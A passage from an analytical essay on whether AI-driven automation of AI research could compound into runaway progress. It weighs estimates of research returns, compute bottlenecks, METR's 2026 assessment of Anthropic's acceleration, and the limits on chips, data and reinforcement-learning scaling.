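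The Stockfish estimate isn't precise enough to show that r is below 1. The program's strength also jumped in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to judge positions, and this one improvement had a large effect on the data.

The other estimates rest on much less evidence. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth and a count of people who had published on the subject. They started from a wide range of possible values, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and narrowed it using that single observation. For logic solvers, they derived the rate of efficiency growth by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a statement in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

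Forethought's best guess for AI software is an r between about 1 and 4. This estimate starts mainly from the 1.4 for image recognition, so it isn't independent evidence. Forethought then raises it by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply with better training, such as post-training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Both adjustments are plausible, but they are based on judgement.

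If the number of chips stayed fixed, Forethought would lower its range to about 0.5 to 2. The threshold falls inside that range, so we can't tell from it whether AI research would speed up or slow down once AI was doing it. The size of the reduction depends on how well researchers could cope with a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

More careful researchers can get by with fewer experiments. They can find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and test ideas on small models. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But careful thought can't fully replace testing whether an idea works.

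The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage limits what more labour can achieve. The table below shows how much research input rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, using a standard formula that weights the two inputs equally.

| σ | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows a million-fold |
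|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold | 250,000-fold |

When σ is 0.5, even infinite labour would only double the research input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a world where AI does the thinking and the number of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1.
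- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research input.
- If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion.

In the example where compute counts for half of research input, σ is 1 and labour's share is a half, so r would have to exceed 2 for an explosion. The estimate was 1.1. If only labour mattered, the threshold would be 1 and the estimate of r would be 2.3. Whether the same growth in efficiency is enough for an explosion therefore depends on how much compute contributes to research.

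Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute. If compute gets cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using much more of it per employee, the two are good substitutes.

Over this period, the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies used far more calculations per employee. This gave an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of each company's largest training runs instead of raw calculations. AI models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. On this measure, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate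 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements. They also assumed that every company divided its compute each year as OpenAI had in 2024, with a third as much for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

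The estimate based on raw compute has better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change σ, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero.

The best measure may lie between the two. Researchers don't need to repeat every experiment at full size, but the re-tests of optimizers showed that small experiments can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute in their model of self-improving AI as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, training compute, the compute for running AI researchers, and data. A shortage of any one could weaken the feedback even if AI labour were plentiful.

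### How much compute past methods needed

Another way to judge the importance of experimental compute is by how much of it earlier discoveries used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

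Many of the 36 innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have developed about half of the 36.

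Compute use, though, grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the innovations that used almost none. Discoveries may have come to require more compute, or researchers may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips. Barnett points out that his figures measure how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed.

Training compute for frontier models grew even faster, at about fivefold a year. The experiments behind these innovations therefore shrank by about half each year relative to the largest training runs. This is evidence that useful experiments don't have to be close to frontier size.

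But the original papers leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models, and both could have used far more compute than the successful experiments. Barnett's list also excludes post-training and the methods that companies keep secret. Including all of these might make compute look much more important.

A method can also take little compute to discover but need a lot to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that help at every scale from methods whose main benefits appear in large models. It puts layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention in the first group, and the Transformer and mixture of experts in the second.

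They tested some of these methods on small language models of two sizes. The methods expected to help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those expected to need scale made the smaller models worse but roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. The experiment didn't include models large enough for these methods to improve on the baseline.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that the Transformer was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute, and mixture of experts to about a sevenfold increase. These rough figures don't account for differences in training data. They suggest that researchers with a fixed number of chips could still find useful methods but might miss some of the most valuable ones.

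Forethought raises a similar concern about its own estimates. Whenever the supply of chips grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. With a fixed supply, they would have to keep looking at the same scale, so returns might fall faster than in the historical data. And if growing compute drove much of the measured efficiency gain, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, then some of the gains attributed to research when estimating r came from buying more chips.

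### How estimates of r go wrong

Leaving out an input or dividing growth rates too early can more than double the estimate. There are several other ways to get a misleading value:

- The measure of research input may be too narrow or too broad. For chess programs, it could include only the people who work on the best ones or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow measure often grows much faster because it starts from a small base, and this makes r look lower.
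- Higher spending may not buy proportionally more research. A company that doubles its budget may spend part of the increase on higher pay for the same people. New researchers may also be less productive than the ones it already had.
- Nobody observes efficiency directly. In the labour-only example, a twofold yearly gain would give an r of 1.5 and a tenfold gain would give 4.9. Estimates for language models cover at least that range.
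- The efficiency figures mostly concern training. The argument about AI researchers depends on how cheaply a finished model runs, which may improve at a different rate.
- Promising results can attract researchers. If companies hire more people because progress is already speeding up, the data may make the new staff look more productive than they are.
- The available cases may not be typical. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they couldn't construct a measure of all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs. They reported the cases where they trusted the data most.

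Even a long data series may contain little information if its variables all rise together. In the US data, research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculated that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of such data contain only about as much information as three independent observations. They couldn't reject the possibility that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). For Stockfish, where testing and progress moved together less closely, they found clearer evidence of an effect (p = 0.004).

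This problem is worse in AI, because labour, experimental compute and efficiency have all grown rapidly for only a decade or so. To separate their effects, researchers need cases where one input changes much more than the others. A company whose AI tools greatly increased its research labour while its experimental compute grew slowly would be one, but only if outsiders could measure both.

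## Testing whether AI tools now speed up AI research

Anthropic may be such a company. Its staff use Claude for much of their research, and from 12 August to 29 October 2026 METR examined internal data to find out how much this speeds them up. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR says it saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

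### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The public version of the assessment relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike the public index, AECI covers models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

The estimated 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 comes from AECI scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR's recent trend line rises 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

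Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the index's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Many news reports say instead that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's comparison period is longer than that. Infobae reports that METR thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the past year's 29 points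 would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which may explain some of the jump. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, because the unreleased models after Mythos kept improving quickly.

AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. It could also understate progress. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes underestimated the growth in models' real-world effects.

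### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had compute figures for many parts of Anthropic's training, so it could compare growth in compute with growth in scores. Readers can't repeat that comparison because of Anthropic's redactions.

With training compute ruled out, the possible causes include AI tools, extra staff, better data and new training methods. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working on its own.

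More compute for experiments could also have contributed, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can keep its training runs on trend while giving its researchers many more chips for testing ideas.

The full assessment ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

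METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that the researchers at both organisations who saw it were very unsure how to combine them. The METR team still disagrees internally, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand, so this change of view deserves some weight, though much less than evidence that outsiders can examine.

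### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, AI tools must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates this multiplier, or *uplift*, in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The first step is to separate progress due to methods from progress due to training compute. Suppose progress used to be 10 units a year, with 5 from methods and 5 from compute. If progress doubles to 20 while compute still adds 5, methods must add 15, three times as much as before. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

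The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

pace of new methods = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute follows its previous trend, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

The table below shows the results of these two steps under different starting assumptions. AI's share of the acceleration here means its share of the extra progress.

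| Overall pace compared with before | AI's share of the acceleration | Methods' earlier share of progress | Required pace of new methods | Required labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2 times | 100% | 39% | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 50% | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.63 times | 80% | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
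| 1.3 times | 80% | 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 50% | 4.2 times | 18 times |

The 39% comes from the earlier estimates that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold. The answer depends most on the overall pace, varying from 2 to 18 across METR's range.

The second step also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, higher than Cotra assumes, the required labour falls to about 3 to 6 times its old level. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research input, so AI couldn't triple the pace of new methods without extra experiments. If Anthropic doubled its experimental compute relative to the old path, the required labour would halve, to between 2 and 4.5 times.

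Cotra's third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the necessary uplift to about 10 after several months of faster progress.

The size of that adjustment depends on the returns to research, r. In the earlier example, efficiency normally triples every year and r is about 1.1 once experimental compute counts as half of research input. After six months with new methods arriving at twice the old pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been. Keeping up that pace then takes about 1.65 times as much research input, or 2.7 times as much labour. This raises the fourfold uplift to elevenfold, close to Cotra's guess.

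But if methods arrive at three times the old pace, the ninefold uplift becomes 66-fold over the same six months. Anthropic's staff report nothing close to this. Either AI caused less of the acceleration, or experimental compute grew faster, or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as assumed. Cotra's result of 10 is reasonable under one set of assumptions, but small changes to them alter it greatly.

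Cotra notes that the calculation's result matches the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic employees report. METR considers those reports very weak evidence, so the match does little to confirm the calculation.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this increase to estimate uplift, meaning how much additional research it represents, in a note the organization published in July. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

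Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. With the same type of formula that Cotra uses, uplift is:

8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The result barely depends on how easily code can replace other research work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
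| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and more on the rest of their job. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes them extremely fast at it. In the last row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding and need a smaller speedup to get the same increase in code. The smaller speedup and the extra time spent coding nearly cancel out.

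Kwa also considers a case in which AI speeds up the most important code much less than routine code. The estimate then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

A larger doubt is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same functions, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as ones that draw elaborate charts for a single check.

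Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is an uplift of about 2.5. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that gives labour slightly more weight than experimental compute. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. If methods account for half of progress, making research 1.77 times as fast raises the overall pace by only about 40%.

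Kwa's data end in June, before Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4, so his estimate doesn't contradict Cotra's figure for October. But it implies that even if code output doubled again to 16 times its old level, the rest of a researcher's work would also have to go six times as fast for total uplift to reach Cotra's figure of 10. The difference between the two estimates therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps with work besides coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

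### Why researchers misjudge their own speed-up

A randomised trial suggests that people who use AI every day are not well placed to judge how much it helps. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's summary of the trial, which took place in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

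Using AI increased the time the developers took to complete tasks by 19%. Before they started, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. The misjudgement is more relevant, because an assistant that produces code within seconds may feel fast even if checking and correcting the code takes longer than writing it by hand.

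Kwa says that METR couldn't repeat the trial because AI now helps developers so much that they didn't want to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that the benefit is real, but doesn't show how large it is.

People may also report how much faster they work, when what matters is how much more valuable their work is. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. If AI lets someone make ten charts in the time one used to take, but only one of them is useful, their speed has risen tenfold while the value of their work has hardly increased.

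Individual output also does not translate directly into a company's progress, because a researcher who designs experiments three times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for chips. The best definition of uplift therefore covers the whole job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI assistance that is as valuable as having every technical employee work without AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the paper, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models achieved this in spring 2026, when the median response in the company's own survey was fourfold.

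By October, the average in informal Slack polls had reached about 12, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers may still show a trend if people exaggerate by a similar factor each time. But Slack polls only include people who choose to respond, and expectations can rise as the tools improve. METR (2026) raised similar concerns about an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

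### One training method reaching two companies

Anthropic's acceleration may have a cause other than AI tools. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the user nostalgebraist argues that it could be a late version of the acceleration OpenAI went through in 2024.

The ECI record began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the change came from OpenAI, whose models improved so quickly that they began to set the record and determine the industry's trend. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster at that time.

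Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025, on both the public ECI and AECI. The change looks much like OpenAI's, with roughly straight lines before and after, the second about twice as steep. Anthropic was improving a little faster before its acceleration than OpenAI was before its own, so it also improved faster afterward and caught up.

OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once. Most people attribute OpenAI's acceleration to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. But if reinforcement learning had doubled the pace and AI tools had then doubled it again, nostalgebraist would expect a company to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

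METR's caveats are consistent with this. It thinks that causes other than AI tools were important in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. A company that adopted an important method late would show that pattern.

The rival explanation also has to account for the delay, since a capable competitor with plenty of chips might be expected to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models in less than a year. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the method earlier but took longer to scale it up. METR could look for such a change because it had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, and it still credited AI with most of the current acceleration.

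Reinforcement learning might have started the acceleration, and AI tools might have kept it going as its first gains faded. METR's distinction between the causes in late 2025 and those in October 2026 fits this view. But the public ECI record has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so the gains from reinforcement learning don't necessarily fade within a year.

### Evidence that would separate the two

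The explanations predict different things about data that AI companies already have:

| Measurement | If AI tools are the main cause | If reinforcement learning arrived late |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of Anthropic's pre-training | Improves faster than before | Stays on its old trend |
| Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning | Needs no unusual rise | Rises sharply around late 2025 |
| OpenAI's rate of progress in 2026 | Rises a second time | Stays at its post-2024 rate |
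| Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027 | Keeps rising if the tools keep improving | Stays steady or slows |

Data on pre-training efficiency would be especially informative because pre-training comes before reinforcement learning. There is no obvious reason why a new way to do reinforcement learning would speed up improvements in pre-training, whereas AI tools should help with both. METR has seen Anthropic's efficiency data for each stage, but the public hasn't.

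The public evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Its base models began to improve much faster in 2026, though this could be one large step rather than a faster trend. Late reinforcement learning at Anthropic can't explain that change. But OpenAI's researchers have AI tools too, and the public ECI record showed no second acceleration up to September.

A more direct test would be an experiment in which a company randomly chooses some research teams to use only last year's AI models for a month and compares their progress with that of the other teams. One month would be too short to measure the quality of research ideas, and competing companies would be reluctant to slow down any team. But even a small experiment would measure the effect of AI tools without relying on a historical baseline.

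### How AI performs on real work

If AI speeds up research, it should also perform well on the messy tasks of everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI performs much worse on these tasks than on benchmarks.

Naam compares the companies' internal data with two influential projections. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons, and the other is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In real research at OpenAI, AI could handle only much shorter tasks than either projection implied. The gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of tasks AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the projections predicted.

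He blames the selection of benchmark tasks. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be clearer than ordinary work. The same objection applies to AECI. METR partly accepts this objection, since it limits its conclusion about doubled progress to well-specified tasks.

The slow growth on real tasks doesn't rule out a large speed-up in research. An assistant that reliably handles only 30-minute tasks could still save a researcher hours every day. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI helping people rather than working alone. Naam's evidence is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon carry out long projects without supervision than against a speed-up in research.

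Real-work data have their own selection problem, because people may give better tools harder and vaguer tasks. This would hold down success rates even if the tools were improving a lot. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has released less detailed figures than OpenAI, so his comparison doesn't directly test METR's finding.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly during 2026. In April, the company wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress, and that AI was helping much more with engineering than with research judgement. In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but still not twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that assessment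 because its tests were too easy for the newest models.

The September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7 times, which METR raised to 1.9 by adding unreleased models.

The August statement compares the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while METR's figure compares current progress with past progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, the same researchers would now make slower progress without AI than they did in the past. AI could then be doubling the pace of research even if overall progress were less than twice as fast as before.

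The distinction affects Anthropic's safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
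2. The acceleration can plausibly be attributed to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In documents for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. That is reasonable, but METR's range extends down to 1.3, and Anthropic may have sustained a faster rate in the past than METR's baseline, which would make the threshold harder to reach. But the second condition requires only that the explanation be plausible, so Anthropic could meet it before anyone settles the dispute over reinforcement learning.

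METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also questions Anthropic's August position. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. On 5 November, he promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress and where it stands relative to the threshold. Data on experimental compute and reinforcement learning would help readers most in checking that analysis, but Anthropic withheld that kind of data from METR's public version.

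### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubling caused by AI tools could be a one-time increase in pace or the start of continuing acceleration. Cotra points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

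Cunningham and colleagues were more cautious in September, when their rough calculation found the feedback still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. The example used to test Cotra's third step shows why a large speed-up can occur alongside a weak feedback loop. If new methods arrive at twice their old pace, labour uplift has to grow 2.7-fold every six months, or about sevenfold a year, to maintain that pace, and faster still to produce further acceleration.

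Self-reported uplift at Anthropic doubled in a few months. If that took four months, uplift is growing eightfold a year, barely above the sevenfold needed to keep progress from slowing. The polls are too unreliable to show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold, which also depends on r. If r were 2 instead of 1.1, uplift would have to grow only threefold a year, and eightfold growth would make progress accelerate rapidly.

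## Testing the case for a slowdown

METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, but a limit could appear later or at another company. Falling research productivity is one reason to expect a slowdown. Even with researchers finding methods as fast as ever, progress could also slow if the easy gains from a new method run out, compute grows more slowly, or developers run short of training data and tasks that a computer can check.

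### When a new method runs out of cheap gains

The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute only while it takes up little of the budget. If this compute starts at 1% of a fixed training budget and grows tenfold a year, it uses the whole budget after two years.

In practice, developers add reinforcement learning to pre-training. If pre-training stays at 100 units of compute, the costs look like this:

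| Year | Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Rise in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase is almost free, while the fourth makes training about nine times as expensive.

The real increase was faster at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, reports that OpenAI used about ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI calculated that at this pace, reasoning training would reach the limit on total training compute perhaps within a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, a developer gets three of these gains a year at the fast pace and 0.6 at the slow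 one, so the yearly gain from extra reinforcement learning falls by 80%.

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) arrived at a similar date. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind and could increase their reinforcement learning compute tenfold once more at little extra cost.

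These estimates imply that the limit should have started to take effect by about mid-2026. But GPT-6 Astra set an ECI record of 166 that September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That score is almost exactly on the trend since 2024. If progress after GPT-5 had returned to the older rate of 6 points a year, the record would have been about 157.

Epoch AI had noted in 2025 that better data or algorithms might explain most of the progress in reasoning models. Better pre-training may have helped too. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether its growth slowed on schedule.

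### Limits on chips, power and spending

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, helped by existing factories that could switch from making other chips. Factories can make that switch only once. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

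Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. On those assumptions, their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate between about 2028 and 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, gives a similar date.

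After that, the companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and three doublings would take it to $8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025) argues that construction time could slow compute growth sooner.

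Computing capacity can grow faster than the power supply, which makes electricity a less rigid limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The ratio of computing capacity to power has therefore grown by about 40% a year. If better chips account for that increase and keep improving at the same rate, computing capacity could still grow by about 40% a year at a site that got no more power.

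Slower growth in compute would slow progress but not end it. By the earlier estimates, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 14-fold. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold, effective compute would still grow sevenfold, and progress measured on a logarithmic scale would slow by about a quarter. The slowdown would be larger if researchers also found fewer methods because they could run fewer experiments.

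Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving. Software also helps companies use chips better. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than supply, so developers may have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

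### Shortages of data and checkable tasks

Pre-training depends on text, and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the supply of natural text will become a constraint around the end of the decade. Reinforcement learning instead needs difficult problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems, but didn't say when.

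Problems also become less useful for training as models improve. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, each scores the same as the average, so the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. For a problem that a model solves 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of sets of eight attempts. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems just to keep training.

The shortage may be worse outside mathematics and programming. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2025, reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most over GPT-4o in areas where a computer could check the answers. Developers can pay experts to write more tasks or have AI generate them. Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied tasks have probably made reinforcement learning considerably more efficient since o3. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of when checkable tasks would run out.

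### Whether recent gains cost too much to continue

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that reasoning models improved mainly by using more compute for each answer, which users or companies have to pay for every time. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier model that he assumes was its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher, but with answers of the same length it would have scored only 6 points higher. The other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from reasoning that was up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science benchmark and 92% on another mathematics benchmark.

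These percentages understate the importance of reinforcement learning, because that training taught the model to use such long reasoning productively. Ord's practical point still holds, since longer answers cost more.

Improving models through further training also seems to take a lot of compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

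Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase. Developers had already made an increase of about that size by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training costs, because they started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's charts have few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

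#### Costs compared with human workers

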